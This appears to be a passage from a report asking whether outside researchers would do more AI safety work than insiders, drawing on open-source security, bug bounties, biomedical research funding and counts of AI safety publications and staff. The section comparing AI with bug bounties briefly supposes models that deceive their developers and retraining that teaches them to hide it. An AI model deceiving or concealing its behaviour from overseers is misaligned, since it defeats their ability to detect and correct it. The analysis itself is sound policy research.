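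The Linux Foundation and Harvard approached contributors to the most widely used open source projects for a survey and also issued an open invitation. They received 1,866 responses, according to AIwire's *Open Source Survey Reviews Project Security and Sustainability Issues* (2020), and their report used answers from 1,196 contributors.

The motives of open-source contributors suggest that outsiders may have a private stake in capabilities. Someone who owns no shares in a software company may still need a program to do something new, and adding that feature benefits them in a way that fixing an obscure flaw does not. Contributing can also help a career. In the Linux Foundation's *Open Source Jobs Remain Secure During COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020), 56 per cent of respondents said their open-source work had been important in getting their current job.

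But the 2.27 per cent figure is easy to misread. More than half of the respondents earned money specifically for developing FOSS, so the sample was not mostly hobbyists. The question covered only time spent responding to security issues, not the care a good programmer takes while writing ordinary code. The average could also hide a small group of specialists, since it would be almost the same if 23 in every 1,000 contributors worked only on security and the rest did no security work.

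The survey also did not cover programmers who work on companies' closed products, so it cannot show whether outsiders neglect security more than insiders do. It does show that contributors can spend very little of their time on security even when access is open.

In *An Empirical Study of the TianoCore Community* (2026), a survey of an open-source firmware project, the 13 respondents consistently ranked security flaws as the most urgent kind of bug. The sample is very small, and people can call a problem urgent and still leave it to others, as many AI researchers seem to do with safety. Developers may leave security to others partly because they lack the skills. *A Mixed-Methods Study of Open-Source Software Maintainers On Vulnerability Management* (2024) notes that maintainers, the people who look after a project and decide which changes to accept, typically have no background in security.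 The study included interviews with 22 maintainers.

### Do many eyes find flaws?

Supporters of open source have often argued that it is secure because so many people can inspect it. The programmer Eric Raymond expressed this idea as "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", which he called Linus' Law after Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux. *Secure open source collaboration* (Meneely and Williams, 2009) tested the idea on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Meneely's 2011 doctoral dissertation, *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security*, extended the work to the programming language PHP and to Wireshark, a network traffic analyser.

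For the kernel, Meneely took the 10,454 files that developers had changed in the 16 months before a release, counted how many people had changed each one, and checked whether anyone later fixed a security flaw in it. Files with a known flaw had an average of 5.0 developers, and the others had 2.2. Of the roughly 60 files with nine or more developers, 44 per cent had a flaw, compared with less than 3 per cent of the rest. The other two projects showed the same pattern.

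This does not mean that each extra developer made a file less secure. The vulnerable kernel files had also gone through more than three times as many changes, and every change can introduce a mistake. The data include only flaws that somebody found, and researchers and attackers may search heavily used files harder. Raymond's claim also covers people who test or read the code, whereas Meneely counted only those who changed it.

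Still, the result counts against the hope that security improves automatically as more people contribute. Files were also more likely to have a flaw when groups of developers who otherwise worked separately had changed them. Outsiders who download a project and work on it alone are especially likely to lack coordination with other developers.

### Heartbleed

A famous flaw in OpenSSL, a free code library that websites and phones use to encrypt connections, shows how few people may look at open code. One feature lets a computer check that a connection is still alive by sending a short message and stating its length. The other computer then sends the message back. OpenSSL did not check that the stated length was correct. An attacker could send a single letter, claim that it was 64,000 letters long, and receive whatever lay next to it in the other computer's memory, possibly including passwords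 and private keys.

The flaw became public in April 2014 under the name Heartbleed. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (Walden, 2020) cites an estimate that between 24 and 55 per cent of popular websites using this kind of encryption were exposed. According to OpenForum Europe, an open-technology think tank, the flaw had gone unnoticed for two years.

Outsiders both introduced the flaw and discovered it. A doctoral student in Germany contributed the feature that contained it, and the core developer who reviewed the code overlooked the missing check. A Google engineer and a Finnish security company later found the flaw independently.

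During that time, almost nobody was responsible for looking for flaws in OpenSSL. The project had no full-time developers, received about $2,000 a year in donations and had a backlog of nearly 1,500 unresolved issues. According to Ericson's *How the OpenSSL community was built on Heartbleed*, it had fewer than ten regular contributors. Many rich companies depended on the library, but each could leave the others to pay for securing it, the free-riding that public goods theory predicts.

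A few weeks after Heartbleed, 19 companies committed almost $4 million to a fund for critical open-source projects, as OpenForum Europe reports. The fund paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and a security audit, and other donations paid for two more developers. OpenSSL introduced compulsory code review, wrote many more tests and deleted obsolete code.

OpenSSL recorded 91 security flaws from 2014 to 2016, about 30 a year, compared with four a year before. Only five were in code written after Heartbleed, so the rest were previously unreported mistakes in older code. Over the next three years the count fell to about seven a year, and the flaws were less severe on average. Walden concludes that a project may have few known flaws because nobody is making much effort to find them.

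Attention also brought in many new people. Only 51 people had contributed code before Heartbleed, and 554 did so between then and the end of 2019, though 331 of them contributed just once. Because the money and the volunteers arrived together, it is hard to tell how much each improved security. Automated tools also helped. The method of discovery is recorded for 16 of the flaws, and all 16 were found by *fuzzing*, in which a program feeds the software random or malformed input. But anyone could have run such tools on OpenSSL before 2014. The code was open to outsiders, but for years hardly anyone had a strong enough reason to work on its security.

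### Paying outsiders to look

A *bug bounty* gives outsiders such a reason by paying them to report security flaws. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024) explains how these programmes work. A company publishes a list of the products it wants outsiders to test, along with rules for testing them, and gives legal protection to those who follow the rules. It pays only the first person to report a flaw, and only if the report is valid. The finder must report the flaw privately so the company can fix it before attackers learn of it.

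*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined three years of bounties for the Chrome and Firefox browsers. Google paid about $580,000 for 501 reports on Chrome, and Mozilla paid about $570,000 for 190 reports on Firefox. Both programmes were cost-effective compared with hiring full-time security researchers. Most recipients received only one reward.

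*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) covered Firefox and Chromium, the open-source project that supplies most of Chrome's code. It used a much longer record and counted all valid outside reports, including duplicates.

| Browser and period | What the researchers counted | Outsiders' share |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome, three years to about 2013 | Patched flaws found through bounties | 28% |
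| Firefox, three years to about 2013 | Patched flaws found through bounties | 24% |
| Chromium, 2008–2022 | Valid security reports | 48% |
| Firefox, 2012–2022 | Valid security reports | 30% |

These figures measure outsiders' share of all findings, not the share of outsiders' work that goes to safety. For people in a bounty programme, that second share is close to 100 per cent, because the programme pays only for security work. Such a programme will almost certainly raise the ratio of security work to other work unless the company cuts its own security work in response.

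How much outside research adds depends on whether insiders would soon have found the same flaws. Atefi and colleagues found significant differences between insiders' and outsiders' reports. In Chromium, insiders most often reported code that reads or writes beyond the memory set aside for it, the kind of mistake behind Heartbleed, while outsiders most often reported code that uses memory after the program has released it. Versions already in public use accounted for 79 per cent of outsiders' reports and 50 per cent of insiders'.

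Only about 9 per cent of the flaws in Chromium's public versions were found independently more than once. This suggests that many flaws would have stayed hidden for longer without the person who reported them, although a quick fix also leaves others less time to find the same flaw. Both results support the productivity claim, and both could arise without insiders having an optimism bias, simply because outsiders look in different places.

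Bounty hunters and attackers sometimes focus on different flaws. In Chromium, 71 per cent of the flaws that attackers are known to have used were rated "high" severity, compared with 45 per cent of those that outsiders reported. The comparison is rough because Atefi and colleagues could identify only 37 flaws used by attackers in Chromium and 18 in Firefox. They still suggest changing the rewards to shift hunters' attention.

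### When Google raised its rewards

A change at Google shows that rewards can do this. In July 2024 the company raised its top payment for flaws in its most sensitive services from $31,337 to $101,010 and left the payment for the least sensitive ones unchanged. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compared the 18 months before the change with the six months after.

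After the rewards rose, Google received reports of three more flaws a month in its most sensitive services. The number of flaws with exceptionally good reports rose from 1.5 to 4.7 a month. Neither figure changed significantly in two other Google programmes whose rewards had stayed the same. The number of newcomers did not rise noticeably, but a small group of them were unusually productive, and existing participants found more of the valuable flaws. Flaws of middling importance made up a smaller share of the total, so researchers probably diverted some of the extra effort from them.

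Most of the researchers worked for Google and used its private data, and something else may have changed at the same time. Some of the productive newcomers may also have come from other companies' programmes, in which case those companies lost part of what Google gained. Even so, this is better evidence than the contributor survey about what draws outsiders to security work. People who choose their own tasks mostly build what they need or enjoy, but some skilled people will look for serious flaws if the pay is good enough.

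The sums are modest for a company of Google's size. In 2024, Google received 337 valid reports on Chrome and paid 137 researchers $3.4 million, an average of about $10,000 per report (Google, 2025). In 2025, it paid more than 700 researchers over $17 million across all its programmes, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*.

### Too many reports

AI has since made it much easier to write a report, even about a flaw that doesn't exist. By March 2026, outsiders had sent Google more reports about Chrome than in all of 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI takes on a bigger role in finding Chrome vulnerabilities* (2026). Google asked them to focus on flaws that its own tools were likely to miss. SecurityWeek reported that Google also cut its standard Chrome payments, some to a tenth of their former level, and began to favour short reports with proof that the flaw exists.

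In October, Google suspended the bounty programme for its open-source software until 2027 because it was receiving a growing number of automated reports, the vast majority of them invalid (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). If checking a report takes two hours and one in twenty is valid, the company's engineers spend 40 hours checking reports for every flaw they confirm, time they could have spent looking for flaws themselves.

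Insiders have the same technology as outsiders and better access. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Google: We fixed More Chrome Bugs in June* (2026) reports that two versions of Chrome released in June contained 1,072 security fixes, more than the 1,036 in the previous 23 versions combined. If outsiders had found half of the earlier flaws and kept finding them at the same rate per version, they would have found about 45 of the 1,072, or 4 per cent. Outside reports also rose, so the real share may well be higher, but the older percentages are now a poor guide to how much outsiders contribute.

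### Contests to break ciphers

Cryptographers have directed outsiders towards security with rules and prestige more than with money. In 1997 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited anyone to propose a new standard cipher, a method of scrambling data so that only someone with the key can read it. Entrants had to publish their designs in full, and anyone could then try to break them. Rival cryptographers found a weakness in Deutsche Telekom's entry during the conference where the company presented it. Two Belgian researchers designed the winning cipher, which became the Advanced Encryption Standard and is still used around the world.

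NIST later ran a similar contest for methods that could withstand quantum computers. In 2022 Ward Beullens, a researcher at IBM, showed that a laptop could recover a key from Rainbow, one of the finalists, in a weekend. A few months later Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven in Belgium broke another candidate, SIKE, in about an hour on a single processor core. NIST had advanced SIKE to a further round weeks earlier, and specialists had studied the idea behind it for over a decade.

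These attackers could gain from finding flaws even if they were not altruists. Breaking a well-known cipher makes a cryptographer's name, and some attackers have entered competing designs. The organizers turned that ambition into security work by publishing every design and leaving years for attacks before anyone had to rely on the winner. However, security is the whole purpose of a cipher, so the contests show how well outsiders can test a design but little about how they would divide their time between security and new features.

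### Where the analogy with AI fails

A bounty or a contest needs a clear test of success. A bug hunter can send a short piece of code that crashes a browser, and an engineer can check it by running it. A cryptographer can produce the secret key. Someone who finds a prompt that makes a chatbot give dangerous instructions can offer similar proof, and Google already pays for some flaws in its AI products. But nobody has an equally simple way to prove that a model would deceive its developers in a situation that has not yet arisen. Rewards could draw researchers away from such problems to failures that are easier to demonstrate, much as Google's higher payments seem to have drawn attention away from middling flaws.

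Flaws in AI models are also harder to repair than flaws in ordinary software. Once engineers understand a flaw in a browser, they can usually rewrite a few lines and send users an update. A developer that finds deception in a model may have to retrain it, and the new training may only teach the model to hide the deception better. If the weights are public, the developer cannot make people replace the copies they already have.

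Security fixes also rarely make a browser more powerful, but AI safety work can make AI much more capable, as training from human feedback did. A programme that pays outsiders only for safety work may therefore favour safety over capabilities less than a bug bounty favours a browser's security over its power.

A volunteer with a laptop can add a feature to OpenSSL but cannot train a frontier model, because the computing power costs too much. Outside AI researchers therefore have fewer opportunities for some kinds of capabilities work than open-source programmers have for writing features. The share of their work that goes to safety could be higher than the contributor survey suggests. But limited computing power also restricts their safety work, and they cannot inspect a closed model as freely as anyone can inspect Chromium.

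OpenSSL's recovery also depended on a disaster that people could survive and repair. Website owners installed the corrected code, replaced their keys and asked users to change their passwords, and companies began to pay for work they had neglected for years. An AI accident of that size might attract money and outside researchers to safety in the same way, but they would arrive too late if the first serious failure were irreversible.

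## Evidence from biomedical research

OpenSSL's code was open from the start, so nobody can compare what outsiders did before and after they gained access. Biomedical research allows a better test because, in the late 1990s, academics suddenly got cheap access to some kinds of laboratory mice while the terms for other kinds stayed the same.

### The mice that became cheaper

Biologists study human diseases in genetically altered mice. The *knock-out* method deletes a gene, the *Onco* method inserts one that makes the mouse prone to diseases such as cancer, and the *Cre-lox* method turns a gene off only in chosen tissues. Patents covered all three. The University of Utah never enforced its patent on knock-out mice, but the chemical company DuPont controlled the other two methods and enforced its rights strictly. Academics who wanted an Onco or Cre-lox mouse needed a licence that required them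 to report to DuPont every year, limited what they could share with colleagues, and gave DuPont a claim on revenue from any resulting product. Engineering a new mouse instead took at least 18 months and could still infringe the patents.

After years of protest, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, reached an agreement with DuPont on Cre-lox mice in July 1998 and on Onco mice a year later. According to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016), academics then needed only a one-page form and a small fee.

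*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) used the agreements as a natural experiment. Scientists who create a new strain of mouse publish a paper about it, and others who use the strain normally cite that paper, so citations show who is using each mouse and for what. The sample contained 2,171 papers on new strains, published from 1987 to 1998, of which 28 described Cre-lox mice and 102 described Onco mice. The other 2,041 described knock-out mice or mice with natural mutations, which had been easy to get all along.

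The method, *difference-in-differences*, compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same years. Suppose that citations to a typical knock-out paper fall from 20 a year to 15 as the paper ages, while citations to a similar Cre-lox paper fall only from 20 to 19.5. Without the agreement, the Cre-lox paper would presumably have fallen to 15 as well, so the agreement gets the credit for the extra 4.5 citations, an increase of 30 per cent. The statistical model does this for all the papers at once:

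expected citations = exp(*a* + *b* + *c* + ψ*D*),

where *a* is specific to the paper, *b* to the calendar year and *c* to the paper's age, and *D* is 1 once an agreement has had time to affect that mouse and 0 otherwise. A 2009 draft by Murray and colleagues estimated ψ at 0.264. Since e^0.264 is 1.30, the agreements raised citations by 30 per cent. The increase was 22 per cent in the first three years after a two-year adjustment period and 43 per cent after that.

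The draft also separated citations by whether the senior author, institution, journal or subject keyword had appeared in earlier citations to the same mouse:

| What the researchers counted | New to that mouse | Already linked to it |
|---|---|---|
| Senior authors | +38% | +13% (not significant) |
| Institutions | +27% | +13% (weakly significant) |
| Journals | +38% | +20% |
| Keywords | +26% | −7.5% (not significant) |

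Newcomers therefore accounted for most of the growth, and they took the research in new directions. By the usual measure, they did not lower its standard, because citations in the most prestigious journals rose by 41 per cent. The 2016 article adds that openness did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice. We might have expected a drop if scientists needed strong patents to make the effort worthwhile.

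The exact figures are less certain than the direction. When Murray and colleagues allowed the affected papers to follow their own trend, the estimated initial increase fell to about 15 per cent, growing by 5 per cent a year. The difference between new and established authors was then no longer statistically clear, although the difference in keywords was still clear. After the article came out, Aghion presented the draft's main estimates again in a lecture, *Économie de la science* (2016).

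The two agreements also encouraged outsiders to do different kinds of work, because each removed a different obstacle. Cre-lox mice had been very hard to obtain, and the first agreement more than doubled their citations in basic research journals without clearly changing those in applied journals. Many academics could already get Onco mice from the Jackson Laboratory, a non-profit supplier, but anyone who developed a treatment with them risked a claim from DuPont. The second agreement removed that threat, and applied citations rose by 57 per cent while basic ones hardly changed.

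### Freedom to choose a subject

Murray and colleagues explain the newcomers' variety by academic freedom. In their model, a company can make its researchers take the most practical approach to a problem, but has to pay them extra for work they would rather not do. A university pays less and lets them choose. Let *V* be the value of a finished product, *p* the chance that the practical approach completes the last step towards it, and *α* the chance that the researcher prefers that approach. The basic wage is *w*, and *z* is the cost to a researcher of doing unwelcome work. The expected return on the last step is

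- *pV* − *w* − (1 − *α*)*z* in a company, and
- *αpV* − *w* in a university.

The company does better if *pV* is greater than *z*. Suppose *V* is 100, *w* is 2, *z* is 30, and *p* and *α* are both one half. The company's expected return is 33 and the university's is 23. One step earlier, success is worth only 33 because the last step is still to come. At that stage a company would lose 0.5 on average, while a university would gain 6.25. Early research is therefore better left to people who follow their own interests, and openness helps them by showing them more projects they might like.

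The model gives no reason to expect those interests to favour safety. Academics with a new mouse may study a drug's side effects or look for a better drug. Similarly, open-source volunteers can fix security flaws but mostly add features they need. The mouse study did not measure research on harm, so it cannot show whether newcomers devoted a larger share of their work to such research than established researchers did.

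The agreements were also narrower than the openness Bostrom discusses, because they gave the mice to researchers at non-profit institutions and not to DuPont's competitors. *The Public and Private Sectors in the Process of Innovation* (Aghion et al., 2010) found that public research with Cre-lox mice rose by 47 per cent, while the agreement did not seem to affect companies' patenting. A developer that publishes its methods for everyone should expect a stronger response from companies.

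### What sponsors do to the agenda

Academics who take a company's money remain outsiders to the company but may be less free to choose their subjects. *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018), a University of Sydney announcement, describes a review by Fabbri and co-authors of 36 studies on how corporate sponsors influence what researchers study. Nineteen compared the subjects of sponsored and other research, and showed that companies tend to favour research on products and activities that can be sold. Seven drew on internal company documents, which revealed strategies for reshaping whole fields of research to support an industry's legal and political positions.

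Sponsors can also steer research on harm towards causes other than their products. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites an earlier study in which Fabbri's group examined projects sponsored by food companies. Forty per cent of the projects dealt with lack of exercise as a cause of ill health, and 10 per cent with highly processed food. Research on exercise and obesity contributes to public health, but food companies have an obvious reason to prefer it.

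Most of this evidence compares projects at a single point in time, so it cannot show whether the money changed researchers' minds or went to people who already preferred those subjects. The extent of the influence is also disputed. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* notes that some studies found little distortion of university research from commercial ties. But many such studies rely on what researchers say about their own choices, and researchers may not notice what has influenced them.

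### Findings about harm

Once a study is under way, sponsorship seems to affect its conclusions about harm more than its data. Golder and Loke (2008), in *Is there evidence for biased reporting of published adverse effects data*, searched ten databases for evaluations of whether drug company funding affected the reported risk of side effects. They found no clear sign of major bias in the raw figures. But in four of the evaluations, researchers with company funding were more likely to conclude that a drug was safe, even when their study had found a significant increase in side effects.

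Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017), in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, combined evidence from 75 papers on drugs and medical devices. A ratio above 1 means that the outcome was more common in company-sponsored studies than in others:

| Outcome | Ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Results on benefits favour the product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
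| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Conclusions agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |

If 40 of 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 51 of 100 sponsored studies would. The estimate for harms comes from only four papers and is so uncertain that sponsored studies could be a third less likely to favour the product or almost three times as likely. Poor technique does not explain the pattern, because sponsored studies did as well as others on most standard checks and better on blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who gets which treatment.

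*Association of funding and conclusions in randomized drug trials* found a larger effect on conclusions. The odds that a trial recommended the new drug were 5.3 times as high when for-profit organisations funded the trial as when non-profit organisations did. For example, if 20 per cent of the trials with non-profit funding had recommended the drug, 57 per cent of those with for-profit funding would have. The drugs' effects and side effects did not seem to explain the difference.

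All these comparisons may miss harms that never reached a journal. *Reporting of Adverse Events in Published and Unpublished Studies of Health Care* (Golder, Loke and colleagues, 2016) covers 24 comparisons of how many cases of a particular harm, such as death or suicide, were recorded in published and unpublished documents. In 18 of them, the unpublished documents recorded more cases. An outside researcher who sees only what a company publishes could therefore analyse it honestly and still underestimate the danger.

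Independent researchers can also report results that are too favourable. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* pooled animal experiments on statins, which lower cholesterol. The estimated benefit was nearly three times as large in the 23 studies without industry funding as in the three funded only by industry. Three studies is a very small sample, but the result makes sense, because an academic gains from publishing a striking effect in animals, while a company that believes an exaggerated effect may waste a lot of money on human trials.

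### What patients want studied

Patients are outsiders who bear the risks of the disease and the treatment. The James Lind Alliance, a British initiative, brings them together with carers and clinicians to choose questions for research. The groups collect questions by survey, remove those that existing research has answered, and vote on the rest. At a final workshop, participants agree on the ten most important.

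Crowe, Fenton and colleagues (2015), in *Patients’, clinicians’ and the research communities’ priorities for treatment research*, compared the priorities of the first 14 groups, on conditions from asthma to schizophrenia, with a random sample of 1,682 studies that had recruited patients in Britain. After Crowe and colleagues corrected an error in their table, the treatments divided as follows:

| Type of treatment | Patients' and clinicians' priorities | Non-commercial trials | Commercial trials |
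|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs and vaccines | 18% | 37% | 86% |
| Surgery, radiotherapy, devices and diagnosis | 23% | 31% | 11% |
| Exercise, psychological therapy, education, social care and others | 59% | 32% | 3% |

Companies studied what they could sell, as the argument from private stakes predicts. Researchers without commercial sponsors came much closer to what patients wanted, but still gave drugs twice the share that patients and clinicians did. This may be because drug trials are usually easier to design, and because some questions don't occur to researchers. The asthma group gave high priority to breathing exercises, which led to a randomised trial. A leading specialist said that without the group nobody would have realised how much support the subject had.

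The comparison is limited because the trial register may leave out studies of non-drug treatments, and the groups ranked only their most urgent questions. Preferring exercise to drugs is also not the same as preferring safety. Research on kidney disease shows a similar mismatch. *Assessing the extent to which current clinical research is consistent with patient priorities*, a review of studies of people on or near dialysis, found that only about a fifth of clinical research addressed the ten subjects that mattered most to patients and their carers.

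Some evidence suggests that patients care more about harm than professionals do. *A National Survey Comparing Patients' and Transplant Professionals' Research Priorities* cites a review in which transplant patients emphasised side effects and quality of life, while professionals emphasised technical subjects such as antibodies. The paper's own survey of Swiss patients and professionals found disagreements about other subjects, so the pattern may depend on how researchers ask about priorities.

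How a funder chooses projects also affects what gets studied. Crowe and colleagues describe an earlier comparison of trials that Britain's main non-commercial funders supported between 1980 and 2002. Funders that waited for researchers' proposals mostly paid for drug trials, largely on cancer and heart disease. Funders that chose the questions first and then invited proposals supported a much wider range of treatments and illnesses. Even with funding independent of industry, researchers who chose their own questions did not cover everything that patients needed.

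### AIDS activists and drug trials

*Impure Science* (1996), by the sociologist Steven Epstein, tells the best-known story of patients who changed research. In the 1980s most people with AIDS could expect to die within a few years, and a trial was often their only way to get a promising drug. Some trials gave half the participants a placebo. In the 1986 trial of AZT, the first drug approved for AIDS, 19 patients on the placebo and one on AZT died before the organisers stopped it.

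Many patients refused to follow such rules. Some had a chemist test their pills, and others shared the drug so that everyone got part of a dose. Activists in groups such as ACT UP taught themselves virology and statistics, and argued that trials with rules patients could not accept would produce bad data. They wanted trials to use placebos less and to admit a wider range of people, including those who took other medicines. They also pressed for research on the infections that killed people with AIDS. Community doctors tested an inhaled drug against a common form of pneumonia, and US regulators approved the drug in 1989. Activists later joined the committees that planned federal trials.

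AIDS activists mainly wanted regulators to approve drugs faster, on early evidence such as immune cell counts, before anyone knew whether patients would live longer. This was a reasonable preference for people who might die while waiting. But by 1994, disappointing drugs had changed some activists' minds. The Treatment Action Group asked regulators not to approve saquinavir, the first of a new class of drugs, without a large trial, and other activists objected strongly. Drug companies also wanted faster approval, and Epstein's history has no comparison group, so it can't show how much would have changed without the activists. It does show that people who bear a risk may want more caution or less, depending on what they expect to lose by waiting.

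### From medicine to AI

Researchers outside AI companies are in a different position from these patients. If an advanced AI system caused a global catastrophe, it would kill the developer's employees along with everyone else, so the risk alone would not make outsiders more careful than insiders. The two groups differ in their rewards, much as epidemiologists in the dispute over flu experiments shared the danger of a pandemic but did not receive the grants. Some outsiders also have the AIDS patients' reason to want faster progress. A person with an incurable disease may reasonably accept more risk from AI than a healthy person would if faster progress might bring a cure.

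The difference in risk between outsiders and insiders is clearer when a harm falls mainly on people outside the company, such as those who appear in fake sexual images. These people have a strong reason to want research on prevention, but few of them can do it. A funder could ask them which problems matter most and then commission the work, as British health funders did. Giving researchers access and waiting for proposals would probably produce more varied research, as it did with the mice, but how much of it concerned safety would depend on the researchers' own interests.

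Commissioned work also needs protection from the funder's influence. A developer might fund an outside evaluation, allow the evaluators to report every test result accurately, and still get a more favourable conclusion than the results justify. Publishing the results in enough detail for someone the developer does not fund to interpret them would make such a conclusion easier to catch. But it would not reveal dangerous behaviour that the developer had seen in its own tests and kept from the evaluators.

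## What outsiders work on in AI

Several surveys have counted what universities and companies publish about AI. These counts test the share claim more directly than the evidence from software or medicine. In the closest comparison so far, companies devoted a larger share of their papers to safety than universities did, the opposite of what Bostrom's argument predicts. But companies choose which research to publish, and they have good reasons to release safety work more readily than capabilities work.

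### Universities and companies compared

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and Washington). They used a keyword search and then a language model to identify 1,178 of these as papers on safety and reliability. They divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

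After this adjustment, 12 per cent of the universities' papers and 16 per cent of the companies' papers were about safety and reliability. The totals that Strauss and colleagues give in different places do not quite agree, but the companies are ahead whichever ones we use:

| How the papers are counted | Universities | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Every paper counts in full | 13.0% | 17.8% |
| Adjusted for authorship, as reported | 12% | 16% |
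| Adjusted for authorship, from the appendix totals | 13.9% | 20.0% |

In the reported figures, the ratio of safety papers to other papers is 0.136 at the universities and 0.190 at the companies. If the number of papers reflected effort, university researchers' productivity relative to company researchers would have to be more than 1.4 times as high in safety as in capabilities for them to tilt the field towards safety.

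The definition of safety is broad, with eight categories including alignment, testing, interpretability, privacy, policy, and ethics and bias. The companies concentrated on alignment and testing, while research on ethics and bias came mainly from the universities. A narrower definition that left out ethics and bias would put the universities further behind. However, the alignment category includes work that makes a system functional and helpful, which customers pay for, so part of the companies' lead may be product development.

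The universities published proportionally more than the companies on some harms that companies have little commercial reason to study. They published 2.3 times as many papers overall, but more than six times as many on misinformation (53 against 8). Papers on a range of sensitive uses and risks, including medicine, finance and persuasion, made up only 6 per cent of the universities' total and 4 per cent of the companies'. These counts come from simple keyword searches. A separate review, *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), found 161 empirical papers on how companies try to develop AI responsibly. Academics helped write 87 per cent of them, and company researchers about 20 per cent. Outsiders therefore seem to do most of the published research on companies' own conduct.

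The sample has several weaknesses. Strauss and colleagues took papers from a public database and added research from OpenAI's and Anthropic's websites, including blog posts, but not from Meta's. The six leading universities in the sample also do not represent outsiders in general. The study left out non-profits such as METR and Apollo Research, which work almost entirely on safety. Adding about 170 of their safety papers to the universities' total would bring the outsiders up to 16 per cent. But a fair count would also include every other university, and many of those may do less safety research than these six.

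### Which papers attract attention

Company papers received 119,845 citations, an average of 78 each. University papers received 78,858, an average of 22. The data omit about 13,000 citations to OpenAI's main paper on training from human feedback, which would have widened the gap. A few companies account for most of the difference. OpenAI averaged 278 citations a paper, while Microsoft averaged 32, barely more than the University of Washington's 30. In safety research alone, Carnegie Mellon averaged 90 citations per article and Microsoft 100, according to *AI safety*, a set of counts from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory.

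The productivity claim is about relative advantage, so the citation gap alone is not evidence against it. If company papers received four times as many citations as university papers in both safety and capabilities, neither group would have a relative advantage in safety. The companies' lead in total citations was larger for safety papers than for papers in general, but this is partly because more of their papers were about safety.

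Citation counts also favor some kinds of research over others. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) studied papers from AI conferences between 1995 and 2020. Teams with only company researchers were more likely to write highly cited papers, but university teams drew on more unusual combinations of earlier work. On one measure of unusualness, the median university paper in 2020 scored 2.8 times as high as the median company paper. If safety needs new ideas more than it needs better versions of existing methods, citation counts will understate what universities contribute. None of this evidence settles the productivity claim.

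### What companies leave unpublished

Suppose a company spends 1,000 researcher-years on AI, 5 per cent of them on safety. It publishes 80 per cent of its safety work, because that is good for its reputation, but only 15 per cent of the rest, because publishing more might help its rivals. The public sees 40 researcher-years of safety work and 142.5 of other work, so safety appears to make up 22 per cent of the company's research, more than four times the real share.

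The general rule is

published ratio = true ratio × (fraction of safety work published / fraction of other work published),

where both ratios compare safety work with other work. The rule also works backwards. These are the true safety shares that could lie behind a published share of 16 per cent:

| How readily the company publishes safety work, compared with other work | True safety share |
|---|---|
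| Half as readily | 28% |
| Equally readily | 16% |
| 1.4 times as readily | 12% |
| 5.3 times as readily, as in the example | 3.4% |

The difference between 12 and 16 per cent would disappear if universities published safety work and other work equally readily, but companies published safety work 1.4 times as readily as other work. For example, a company might publish 80 per cent of its safety work and 57 per cent of everything else. That is mild selection, given that Google DeepMind was delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by 2025. Strauss and colleagues also found that Google DeepMind's published output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024.

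Selective publication can hide safety work too. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) found 80 papers on safe AI development from three leading companies, but warned that companies might withhold other safety research because it would help competitors or because nobody wanted to write a paper. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety* (2026) adds that safety researchers at Google DeepMind seem to find it harder to get resources or permission to publish. That claim is second-hand, from people its author knows, but it fits Anthropic's redactions to METR's report.

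The same analysis used a language model to classify 59 posts on OpenAI's blog, 86 on Anthropic's and 233 Google DeepMind papers by their titles. The safety share of Anthropic's posts fell steadily, while OpenAI's rose. Such trends are hard to interpret because titles alone don't show whether Anthropic shifted its research away from safety or its product teams simply began to publish more.

The comparison by Strauss and colleagues is fairly weak evidence against the share claim. It does rule out one easy argument for the claim, that the published record shows universities care more about safety.

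### Counting people and money

Headcounts avoid the problem of selective publication because they include safety researchers whose employers don't publish their work. According to one 2025 estimate, about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety, up from 300 in 2022, and another 500 or so worked on policy and other non-technical subjects. Of the roughly 620 technical researchers at the organisations it lists, Anthropic employed 40, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 and Meta 5. About 85 per cent therefore worked outside these four companies.

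The numbers are rough because the person who compiled them estimated most from the organisations' websites. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley replied that the center had about 18 people in technical safety, not the 10 listed. The list also leaves out many academics who work on safety at places without "AI safety" in their description. The company figures may also be too low, since an outsider can't easily tell who does what inside a large company.

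Even an accurate list would show only that most safety specialists are outsiders. The share of outsiders who work on safety could still be lower than the share at the four companies, because there are so many more outsiders. Suppose the companies had 3,000 researchers in all, so that their 90 safety researchers were 3 per cent of the total. The 530 outside specialists would also be 3 per cent if there were about 17,700 outside AI researchers. The real number is probably larger, since three conferences alone accepted more than 12,000 papers in 2025, most of them with several authors. Outsiders would then have the higher share only if the list had missed many of their safety researchers, which it may well have done.

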